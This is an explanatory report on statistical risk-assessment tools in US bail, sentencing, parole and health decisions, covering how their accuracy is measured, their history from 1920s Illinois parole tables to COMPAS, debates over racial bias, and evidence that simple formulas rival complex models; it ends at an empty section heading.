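# Risk-assessment algorithms in US criminal justice and health policy: reliability, scale and legal challenge

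## What a risk score is and how its accuracy is measured

A risk-assessment tool is a fixed formula or checklist that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a specific future event. Courts, prisons, insurers and health agencies in the United States use these tools to estimate the chance of a new arrest, a missed court date, a large medical bill or a need for care at home. Many of the formulas can be worked out by hand.

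Judges may use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) puts the number of people jailed after arrest at more than 10 million a year. A judge usually has a few minutes to decide whether each defendant threatens public safety and whether they will return to court. A hypothetical county checklist gives two points to a defendant under 23, one for another pending charge, two for a missed court date in the past two years, and one for each earlier violent conviction, up to three. A 21-year-old with another pending charge and a recent missed court date has five points out of eight. If 35 of every 100 past defendants with five points missed court or were arrested again, the forecast is 35%. The county also chooses the cut-off scores that separate risk categories and ties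 a recommendation to each category. The judge can depart from the recommendation, and officials call this an override.

Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes the Public Safety Assessment, which combines age, past misconduct and other facts into three scores, one each for the risk of a new crime, a new violent crime and a missed court date. Past convictions are static factors, which the person cannot improve. Some tools also use dynamic factors, such as drug use or recent misconduct, which can change.

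The same kind of calculation informs decisions well beyond bail. In criminal justice, the predicted event is usually recidivism, or a return to crime, which studies measure as a new arrest, conviction or return to prison within a set period.

| Decision | What the score forecasts | What can turn on it |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Missed court date, new arrest | Release, conditions or detention |
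| Sentence | Recidivism | Prison or community sentence, length |
| Prison placement and credits | Misconduct, recidivism | Custody level, programme places, earlier release |
| Parole and supervision | Recidivism | Release date, intensity of supervision |
| Civil commitment after a sex offence | New sexual offence | Confinement after the sentence ends |
| Health services | Future cost or need | A place in an extra-care programme |
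| Health coverage | Expected need for care | Hours of home care, length of a covered stay |

*Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a federal policy brief from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, classes custody level, programme priority and type of supervision as "low stakes" uses, and bail, sentencing, parole and civil commitment as "high stakes" ones because liberty is at issue. The distinction is not always clear, since in federal prisons a tool called PATTERN affects whether a prisoner can turn credits for completed programmes into an earlier release.

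### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a tool uses one cut-off to flag 420 of 1,000 people as high risk. Police later rearrest 400 of the 1,000, including 280 of those flagged. The base rate, the share of the group to whom the event happens, is therefore 40%.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 280 | 140 | 420 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 460 | 580 |
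| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A judge with a flagged defendant can use the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged defendants who are arrested again, which here is 280 of 420, or 67%. Of the 580 unflagged defendants, who scored below the cut-off, 460 (79%) are not arrested again.

The other two rates are calculated separately for people who were and were not rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool had flagged, 140 of 600, or 23%. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had missed, 120 of 400, or 30%. The same 140 people are therefore a third of everyone flagged but under a quarter of everyone not rearrested, and an advocate can correctly cite whichever figure suits the case.

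Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that come true, is 74% here (280 plus 460, out of 1,000). It is a poor measure when the event is rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined one Florida dataset in which 11% of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. The commercial tool COMPAS was right 89% of the time, about as often as a rule that predicts no violent arrests.

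### Ranking people and getting the level right

Researchers therefore prefer the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, a pair consists of one person from the 400 whom police later arrested and one from the 600 whom they did not. The tool flagged only the arrested person in 54% of pairs, only the other person in 7%, and both or neither in 39%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.73.

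In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for 11 commonly used sentencing tools in independent studies of more than 500 people.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. If every probability were halved, the AUC would stay the same, even though forecasts that had been accurate would now be too low by half. A tool is calibrated if people given the same score have the event as often as the tool forecasts. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, both for Static-99, a checklist for sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool forecast 1.9 times as many new sexual offences as the researchers observed.

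A good AUC therefore cannot show that a cut-off is in the right place. Fazel and colleagues point out that the AUC could be the same whether 30% or 70% of a "high risk" group reoffends, and that even a tool with a perfect AUC of 1 could have the wrong cut-off. A tool with a good AUC can also have a very low PPV when the event it predicts is rare. According to Desmarais and colleagues, typically at most 1% to 3% of defendants on pretrial release have a new arrest for a violent crime. If the invented tool scored 1,000 defendants, 20 of whom would have such an arrest, and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 14 of the 20 and 229 of the other 980. Its AUC would still be 0.73, but its PPV would drop from 67% to 6%. A judge who detained everyone flagged would hold 229 people who would not have been arrested for a violent crime, along with the 14 who would.

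This partly explains a dispute over pretrial tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once promoted them, holds that violent crime before trial is too rare to predict. Desmarais and colleagues reply that the tools predict it much better than chance. Both can be right, because a tool can rank people by risk better than chance even when its flags for violent crime are nearly always wrong.

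Slobogin's *Principles of Risk Assessment* (2018) proposes that courts require an AUC of about 0.75 before a score may affect confinement. The figure comes from the legal standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, conventionally 75% certainty. But an AUC describes a comparison between two people, not the certainty of a finding about the person before the court. Slobogin separately asks for a specific probability for the offender, and the violent-crime arithmetic shows that this second requirement matters more.

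### Formulas against experts

Judges and parole boards predicted behaviour long before they had formulas, and they still do so where they have none. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about long-term dangerousness, although the American Psychiatric Association had told the Court that they should not. Research at the time suggested that at least two in three of their predictions of violence were wrong. Because these predictions are made with or without a tool, the practical test of a tool is whether it is more accurate than unaided judgment.

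*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early test that the sociologist Ernest Burgess ran for the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess scored 21 facts about each man as 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. He then compared his formula with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86% for the formula. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the formula. The formula gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could mark a case "uncertain".

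In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 20 comparisons of expert and formula-based predictions, from several fields, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula matched or beat the expert in all but one. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found a similar pattern. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two sides were close in 48%, and experts were clearly ahead in under 6%. Across the 48 predictions in Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), formulas were ahead in 52%, the two were close in 38%, and experts were ahead in 10%. In both meta-analyses, formulas were often better than experts and seldom worse, but near-ties were common.

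Recht argues that the result follows almost directly from how Meehl set up the comparison. Meehl gave experts and statistical rules the same recorded facts, allowed a short list of outcomes, and judged them by their average over many cases. Among people with identical recorded facts, let *q* be the share who have the event and *p* the probability that a forecaster gives each of them. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's past rate, provided that the future resembles the past. An expert can do better only by knowing a fact that the file lacks. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He granted that clinicians may spot such facts, but replied that someone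 should count how often the exceptions they make turn out to be right.

For crime in particular, the evidence that tools outperform unaided judgment was long weaker than its reputation. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews that favoured structured methods and found that none had directly compared tools with unaided judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and many treated release decisions as predictions, though a board may release someone for reasons other than low risk. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues pooled 31 direct comparisons with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and the advantage held after the researchers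 allowed for flaws in the studies.

The size of the algorithms' advantage over human judgment depends on the conditions. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that online volunteers, shown five facts about each defendant, were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. Lin and colleagues reproduced this result and then changed the set-up. In Florida data where 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, volunteers who were told after each guess whether they were right reached 83% accuracy. Without that feedback they reached 60%, because they kept overestimating risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. Judges seldom get such feedback, but the participants were lay people, so the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced judges.

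Formulas have a smaller lead over human judgment in medicine, so their advantage has to be shown separately in each field. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a systematic review of 41 studies, most with a high risk of bias, reports a median AUC of 0.73 for prediction models and 0.71 for clinicians.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Officials who call a tool reliable may mean that different assessors agree, that its forecasts are accurate, or that its forecasts remain accurate in new places and later years. A tool can have one of these properties without the others. For example, assessors would agree perfectly on a score based on the number of letters in a surname, but the score would predict nothing.

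Agreement between assessors, or inter-rater reliability, matters because most correctional tools still depend on staff who interview people and fill in answers by hand. Researchers usually measure it with a coefficient on which 1 means complete agreement. The Bureau of Justice Assistance cites a review in which fewer than 4% of studies of risk tools had examined it. The Bureau also describes a test by Duwe and Rocque (2017) of MnSTARR, a recidivism tool used in Minnesota's prisons. Staff agreement ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, yet a fully automated version predicted better. Where staff agreement fell to between 0.60 and 0.74, which researchers conventionally call good, the AUC was 0.05 lower than with automated scoring. Duwe and Rocque estimated that this would mean more than 1,000 extra misclassifications among the roughly 8,000 people who leave the state's prisons each year. The test covers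 one tool in one state, and Duwe had published the tool's original development study, but one would expect inconsistent inputs to make scores less reliable.

A risk score is based on past rates in a particular place, so its accuracy elsewhere has to be tested separately. The CSG Justice Center, the criminal-justice arm of the Council of State Governments, states that predictive validity is not a property of the instrument and tells agencies to complete a local validation, a test of the tool on people from the place that will use it. Accuracy can also decline over time. Recht notes that medical risk scores lose their value within years but may stay unchanged for decades.

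The features that make a tool easy to adopt widely can improve some of these properties and weaken others. OxRec, a tool that Oxford researchers developed, needs no extra interview or face-to-face training and takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*. Dropping the interview removes much of the room for assessors to disagree, but it can also remove facts that only an interview brings out, many of them dynamic. Duwe and Rocque suggest replacing an officer's view of whether a prisoner is a "social isolate" with a record of whether the prisoner had any visits. Every clerk will record visits the same way, but the record also reflects how far the prison is from home and whether the family can pay for the journey.

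A county that uses a national formula saves the cost of building its own, but it still has to find out whether the forecasts are accurate for its own population. Small counties have too few cases to check this. Fazel and colleagues cite guidance that a validation study needs at least 100 people who had the predicted event. That means 500 people if the recidivism rate is 20%, and 5,000 if the rate of violent arrest before trial is 2%. A county that releases 250 defendants a year would need two decades to collect 5,000 cases.

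## How the tools developed, from parole tables to commercial software

Most risk-assessment tools still work much as they did a century ago, by assigning points to facts about a person and adding them up. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe such whole-number formulas as still widely used. The facts used have changed considerably, and so have the decisions that depend on the total.

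### Illinois and the first parole tables

Burgess's formula came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 escaping prisoners killed the deputy warden of an Illinois prison, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor faced calls to abolish parole and appointed independent experts, including Burgess, according to Stevenson and Cox (2026) in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. The experts found that the parole board had been spending two or three minutes with each prisoner. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, reports that a researcher sometimes needed days to organize a single case file.

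Burgess collected the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons. He split them by one fact at a time, such as type of offence or work record, and compared each subgroup's rate of parole violation with the average. A man earned one point for each of the 21 facts on which his subgroup had done better than average, so all the facts counted equally. Few men had scores near either end of the scale, where the forecasts were most definite. In the table for 1,000 men that Schuessler (1955) reprints in *Parole Prediction*, the largest group had seven to nine points, and 44% of them broke parole, so a board learned little from a score in that range.

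Some of the facts were the opinions of staff, who sorted men into social types such as "hobo", "gangster", "farm boy" and "ne'er-do-well". Harcourt reproduces the results. At Joliet prison, 71% of the hobos violated parole, against 28% of all men there. At Pontiac, only 14% of the hobos did, so men with the same label violated parole more often than average at one prison and less often than average at another in the same state.

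Other items concerned ancestry. Burgess scored the nationality of a man's father, and his assistant Clark Tibbitts built a version in which being Black counted against a prisoner. California's first parole score had only four items, and one was race. Stevenson and Cox connect the Illinois formula to eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his list included "mental age", a concept eugenicists used to identify people they called feeble-minded. Stevenson and Cox grant that unsavoury origins do not discredit today's tools. Their more important point is that nearly every item was settled by the time of sentencing, and only the prison punishment record could reflect what a man had done since. The formula therefore could not measure reform, the official reason for having parole.

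Illinois adopted the method within a few years. In 1933 its legislature paid for sociologists and actuaries to make predictions, and Laune reports in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* that they applied the method to every male prisoner of the state penitentiary who came before the board. Burgess hoped that forecasts would protect parole itself. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), he described the average man as doubtful, critical and hostile towards parole. He did not want the board to hold every man with even odds until his maximum term expired, and thought it could release some of them under closer supervision.

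The tables soon became inaccurate. Schuessler describes a test by the sociologist Lloyd Ohlin, who compared a table based on parolees from 1925 to 1935 with the records of 8,013 men paroled over the next nine years. The men violated parole significantly less often than the table predicted. Ohlin's remedy was to correct the table every year, using the fairly constant ratio between violations in the first year of parole and violations over all five. Ohlin and a colleague also examined 22 published tables and found that they reduced prediction errors by an average of only 16%, compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Harcourt notes that as late as 1961, only one state besides Illinois used statistical prediction in parole.

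### The Salient Factor Score

The federal parole board, later renamed the US Parole Commission, tested the idea in a 1972 pilot and adopted its own formula, the Salient Factor Score, in October 1973. Two researchers, Peter Hoffman and James Beck, kept Burgess's simple addition because staff could do it easily in the field. The first version used nine items. Hoffman and Beck left out some others that predicted well, such as arrests that had not led to conviction, because they thought it unfair to hold these against a prisoner.

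The score soon lost most of its items on social circumstances. A 1977 version still included opiate dependence and recent work or schooling, but the 1998 version covered only criminal record and age. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a high score means low risk, the reverse of most tools.

The table shows the scores of two invented prisoners. The first committed a federal crime at 24, while on parole and 18 months after leaving prison. His three earlier convictions had brought him probation, six months in jail and 18 months in prison. The second is a man of 42 with the same recent record. A "commitment" is a sentence to custody.

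| Item in the 1998 version | Points available | Aged 24 | Aged 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past convictions | None 3; one 2; two or three 1; four or more 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Past commitments of more than 30 days | None 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Age at the offence, combined with past commitments | 0 to 3, with more for older people and fewer commitments | 2 | 3 |
| No commitment over 30 days, or release from the last one at least three years earlier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
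| Not on probation or parole, in custody or an escapee | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 41 or over | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 at most | 4 | 6 |

Parole examiners looked up the score in a grid. One side listed eight levels of offence severity and the other listed four bands of risk, from "very good" (8 to 10 points) to "poor" (0 to 3). Each cell gave a range of months to serve before release, assuming good conduct in prison. For a crime at the fifth level of severity, the range was 48 to 60 months for a man in the "fair" band, like the 24-year-old, and 36 to 48 for one in the "good" band, like the 42-year-old, so the difference in age alone added about a year. Examiners could set a later date for misconduct or an earlier one for outstanding work in prison programmes, so the dynamic factors could change the release date but not the score.

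In 1994 Hoffman reviewed twenty years of the score's use and found that the 1981 version had kept its accuracy for prisoners released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987, each group followed for three years. This is a much better record than that of the Illinois tables. It is probably due in part to the Commission's continued testing and revision of the score, and to the score requiring little beyond facts that a clerk could find in a file.

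### From parole to sentencing guidelines

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987. The Parole Commission still handles older cases and some prisoners from the District of Columbia. For other federal offenders, the risk of reoffending was now forecast at the start of a prison term instead of the end. The new US Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines as a grid, with offence seriousness on one axis and six criminal history categories on the other.

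The Commission had no time to develop and test its own measure. Maxfield, Harer and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* that the Commission borrowed elements from the Salient Factor Score, added an item on violence from another scale and assumed that much of their predictive power would carry over. The Commission also meant the measure to reflect blame, on the view that people with worse records deserve more punishment whether or not they are more likely to reoffend. It left age out as a matter of policy, although it knew that age predicted recidivism.

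Under the rules in force when Maxfield and colleagues wrote, the 24-year-old received six points for his past sentences, two for offending while on parole and one for offending within two years of release. These nine points put him in Category IV, and the 42-year-old also received nine.

Maxfield and colleagues compared the two measures on a sample of 6,062 US citizens sentenced in the 1992 fiscal year, leaving out those, mostly with long sentences, who had not yet been free for two years. They counted a new conviction, an arrest with no recorded outcome or a revocation of supervision within two years as recidivism. The Salient Factor Score had an AUC of 0.731 and the criminal history measure 0.699. This means that, in pairs of one recidivist and one non-recidivist, the older score correctly ranked the recidivist as the higher risk in about three more pairs out of every 100. When the researchers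 added points for younger people and subtracted points for older ones, the guidelines measure also reached 0.731. With further points that separated true first offenders from everyone else, it reached 0.746, though this last gain is probably overstated because they took those points from the most predictive model in their earlier research.

Age thus accounted for nearly all of the difference, and the Sentencing Commission had good reason to hesitate over it. The experimental version added three points for anyone aged 20 or under, enough to move many of them up a category. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have traditionally considered them less to blame, so a score used for both prediction and blame has to serve at least one of them less well. The Commission dropped the points for recent release in 2010. In 2023 it cut the points for offending under supervision and introduced a reduction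 for people with no criminal history points. Under the 2023 rules the invented prisoner has six points and falls in Category III.

### Interviews, diversion and commercial software

While federal measures were narrowing to criminal record and age, other tools were adding factors. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) distinguishes tools like the Salient Factor Score, which rest mainly on static facts, from a later generation that adds dynamic factors and the needs a programme might address. The best-known of these later tools is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta published in 1995. A trained assessor interviews the person, checks the file and marks 54 items in ten areas. Ten items cover criminal history, and the rest cover education and work, money, family, housing, leisure, companions, alcohol and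 drugs, emotional health and attitudes. Each problem counts one point, as in Burgess's method, so the total runs from 0 to 54.

Andrews and Bonta wanted probation and prison staff to use the answers to plan supervision and treatment, and to repeat the interview later to see whether the person had changed. Because the score can fall, it gives people some credit for effort. The forecast also depends partly on the interviewer's impression of someone's friends or outlook. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, argues that scoring beliefs, peers and family relationships is empirically unsound and raises constitutional questions, including under the First Amendment, which protects belief and association. The objection is weaker when an officer uses the score to choose a treatment programme than when a judge uses it to choose a sentence.

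Virginia's tool had a narrower purpose. After abolishing parole in 1995, the state expected violent offenders to fill more of its prison beds, so lawmakers asked its sentencing commission to find the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders bound for prison and recommend them for other punishments. The commission studied which people convicted of theft, fraud and drug offences were convicted again within three years, and used the results to set the tool's weights. The form, introduced statewide in 2002, added points for past record and for being male, young, unemployed or never married. People at or below the cut-off were recommended for an alternative such as probation or treatment, which the judge was free to reject. For those above it, the ordinary guideline still applied, so the score could lower a recommended sentence but never raise it. The commission set the cut-off to meet the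 target of a quarter, and in 2004 raised it from 35 points to 38 so that more people would qualify, which means that "low risk" partly reflected how many people the state wanted to keep out of prison.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, began developing COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the late 1990s and sold it to courts and corrections agencies as software. Staff answer more than 100 questions using records and an interview, and the software produces separate scales for general recidivism, violent recidivism, pretrial failure and a range of needs. The recidivism scales use only a few of the answers, mainly those on age, criminal record, drug problems and trouble with work or school. The company has not published the weights, and a defendant's challenge to that secrecy reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

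Each COMPAS scale ranks a person from 1 to 10 against a reference group that the company or agency selected. A person with an 8 scored higher than about 70% of that group. The same answers could produce a 6 against a group with more serious records. An 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime, and a judge cannot work out the actual chance from the score alone.

The federal courts meanwhile built tools of their own for the people their officers supervise.

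| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Prediction Index (RPI), 1997 | Eight facts, including age, past arrests, drug or alcohol problems, employment, a college degree and living with a spouse or children | 0 to 9 | Federal probation officers, until the PCRA replaced it |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), from 2010 | 15 scored items on criminal record, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitudes | 0 to 18, in four levels | Federal probation officers, to decide how closely to supervise someone and what help to offer |
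| Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), from 2010 | 11 items, including felony convictions, missed court dates, pending charges, age, education, work, home ownership, drug use and citizenship | 0 to 15, in five levels | Federal pretrial officers, when they advise judges on release |

The RPI was quick to complete but identified little that an officer could help a person change. The PCRA followed the LSI-R in adding more of these changeable, or dynamic, factors. It also brought back the interviewer's judgment, which the Parole Commission had spent years removing.

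### Harcourt's objection

Explicit race items had disappeared from these tools by the end of the twentieth century. Harcourt argued that criminal record had taken their place. In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, he traced how designers had narrowed their formulas to past offending. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he warned that using such tools, even to release people, would significantly worsen racial disparities in prison.

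Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 young men, and 200 in each commit a crime. Police patrol one heavily and catch 100 of them, but only 40 in the other. Any tool that counts convictions gives points to 100 men from the first neighbourhood and 40 from the second, although the two groups offended at the same rate. Suppose also that half of the men with records offend again and that the police catch the same shares as before. They rearrest 25 of the 100 and four of the 40, or 25% against 10%. A validation study that counts arrests would wrongly conclude that men with records from the first neighbourhood are the greater risk. Singh and Castillo make the same point about COMPAS, whose developers used rearrest as the outcome to predict. They argue that where police arrest some groups more readily than others, such data can reproduce that disparity in the forecasts.

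Defenders of the tools reply that a judge without one reads the same record. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the problem is prediction itself, which projects past inequality forward whether a person or a formula does it. She considers both removing inputs that correlate with race and abandoning algorithms superficial at best. Tool designers who rely less on convictions also have few alternatives beyond items like those in the LSI-R, such as jobs, housing and friends, which penalise poverty more directly.

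Adam Neufeld, a former federal official, defends the tools on practical grounds in The Marshall Project's *In Defense of Risk-Assessment Tools* (2017). He cites a New York City study which estimated that an algorithm could have freed 42% of detainees with no rise in missed court dates or crime. The estimate assumes that judges would follow the algorithm. The figures for missed court dates are also more reliable than those for crime, because courts notice a missed date regardless of how heavily police patrol the defendant's street. Slobogin (2024) also expects prison populations to fall significantly if the system is "done properly".

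These replies are persuasive against anyone who would rather leave the forecast to a judge's instinct. But Harcourt proposed sending fewer people to prison without predicting who would offend, so a tool's advantage over judges does not count against his proposal.

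## Few inputs or many: what simplicity costs in accuracy

The tools described so far range from the Salient Factor Score, with six items, to the LSI-R, with 54, and COMPAS, with more than 100. Each extra question takes staff time and is meant to improve the forecast. For recidivism and missed court dates, the improvement is usually small. Formulas that use two to five facts have repeatedly been almost as accurate as far more elaborate ones, for reasons that have more to do with statistics than with crime.

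### Why equal weights do so well

The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes called a model "proper" if it gives each input the weight that best fits past cases. An "improper" model sets its weights some other way, such as by guessing, drawing them at random or counting every input equally, as Burgess had done in Illinois. Dawes compared the two kinds on predictions that psychologists had already studied. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figures for fitted weights come from cases not used to fit the model.

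| Outcome | Cases and inputs | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 facts | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students, 3 facts | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than fitted ones in two of the three rows. A fitted model picks up real patterns in its sample but also chance ones, which do not recur in new cases. Dawes put the break-even point at 15 or 20 cases for each input. Equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had nine cases per input, and fitted weights did clearly better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78.

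Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because a state prison system has records on thousands of people. Dawes also pointed out that quite different weights produce similar rankings. If two inputs are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Items on a criminal record are also correlated, since people with many convictions tend to have many jail terms. Reweighting such items changes few people's places in the ranking, and adding another item of the same kind changes few more.

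Someone still has to choose the inputs and know whether each one indicates higher or lower risk. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did. The doctors knew what to look for but were poor at combining it. Because equal weighting depends on knowing the direction of each input, it does badly when that direction changes from place to place, as it did for Burgess's "hobo" label between Joliet and Pontiac.

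### Two facts against 64

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) ran a harder test, comparing a short formula with modern machine learning on bail decisions. The data covered 165,000 adult cases of nonviolent crime from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015, with 64 facts about each case, 49 on the charges and 15 on the defendant. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 15% of those released then missed a court date.

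The researchers used a third of the cases to train a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees (here 1,000). The forest used all the available facts except race. On the same cases they fitted a second model that used only age and earlier missed court dates. They then rescaled the second model's weights so that the largest was 10 and rounded them to whole numbers to get this table.

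| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

If a court released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points, a 23-year-old who had missed one court date would have 12 points and need to post bail, while a 28-year-old with the same record would have 10 and be released without it. Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, halving the number who face it. The share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. Across the range of possible cut-offs, the table, which uses only age and missed court dates, did almost exactly as well as the random forest.

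Both also did better than nearly every judge. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. They also released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older ones with one. Much of the formula's advantage over the judges therefore came from treating similar cases the same way, which any fixed formula does, no matter how few facts it uses.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. Jung and colleagues estimated those outcomes with a statistical model, then tested how much the figures would change if judges had seen something the data lacked. A hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release, and either doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date, typically moved the estimates by half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds of release,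 and either tripled the odds of a missed date or cut them to a third, moved the estimates by about one point. The result is fairly robust, but it covers only nonviolent cases and missed court dates, in a place where the law did not let judges consider danger to the public.

Simple rules lost more accuracy elsewhere. On 22 public datasets, covering subjects from credit approval to heart disease, rules with at most five inputs had an average AUC of 0.87. Standard regression on all the inputs (38 on average) did about as well, but random forests reached 0.92.

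Jung and colleagues also worked out when simplifying a formula does little harm. Suppose that the full scores of people who miss court and of people who attend form two bell curves of equal spread, and that simplifying adds random noise to each score. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, then

AUC of the short formula = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full formula) / √(1 + γ) )

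where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. A full formula with an AUC of 0.75 falls to 0.73 if γ is 0.25, and to 0.68 if γ is 1. Jung and colleagues call the results comparable even at γ = 1. That is generous, since a drop of 0.07 is more than a third of the whole range that Fazel and colleagues found among sentencing tools.

Models with similar AUCs can also differ in ways that matter to an agency with few places to offer. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 comparison by Duwe and Kim in which regression and random forests had very similar AUCs for recidivism, but the random forests ranked the highest-risk people much more accurately. A prison with 50 places on an intensive programme needs to identify the highest-risk people correctly and can tolerate errors lower down the list.

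### COMPAS, two facts and a crowd

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is the best-known test of a commercial tool against a short formula. It used records from Broward County, Florida, of defendants who had COMPAS scores and could be followed for two years. A formula based on age and number of past convictions was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Since 48% of the sample had a new arrest, predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

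Dressel and Farid compared their two inputs with the 137 of COMPAS, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because the recidivism scales use only a few of the answers. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company that makes COMPAS replied that the study confirmed the tool's validity and that its AUC matched an increasingly accepted standard of 0.70. Neither point shows what the other questions add to the forecast. Farid thought COMPAS had hit a ceiling on accuracy, which fits the Florida bail-age data better than the idea that its designers had been careless.

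The study's other finding, that online volunteers nearly matched COMPAS, did not hold under different conditions, as the experiments on feedback and rare events described earlier showed. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of facts volunteers saw about two sets of people whom officials had scored with the LSI-R. Some volunteers saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others read a paragraph covering the LSI-R's ten areas, from criminal history to drinking. The researchers fitted their own regression model to the same information. The table shows what percentage of eventual recidivists the volunteers, the LSI-R and the model each ranked in the riskier half of each group when all ten areas were available. A random ranking would place 50% there.

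| Group | Volunteers | LSI-R | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,954 probationers, 9% later returned to custody | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| 311 people under supervision, 29% later rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |

With only a few facts, volunteers and formulas did about equally well. The longer description improved the fitted model but barely helped the volunteers rank people. People therefore do worse than formulas when, as is generally the case for judges, the file is long, the event is rare and nobody tells them how earlier guesses turned out.

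The experiment is also the best evidence here that extra inputs can be worth having. The gain did not show up in plain accuracy, because "no" was the best guess for almost everyone, whatever the inputs. The fitted model probably beat the LSI-R for two reasons. Its sample of 1,954 probationers, with about a dozen inputs, was far beyond Dawes's break-even point. It also counted age, which the LSI-R leaves out and which accounted for most of the gap between the two federal scores that Maxfield and colleagues compared.

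### Rules that a defendant can check

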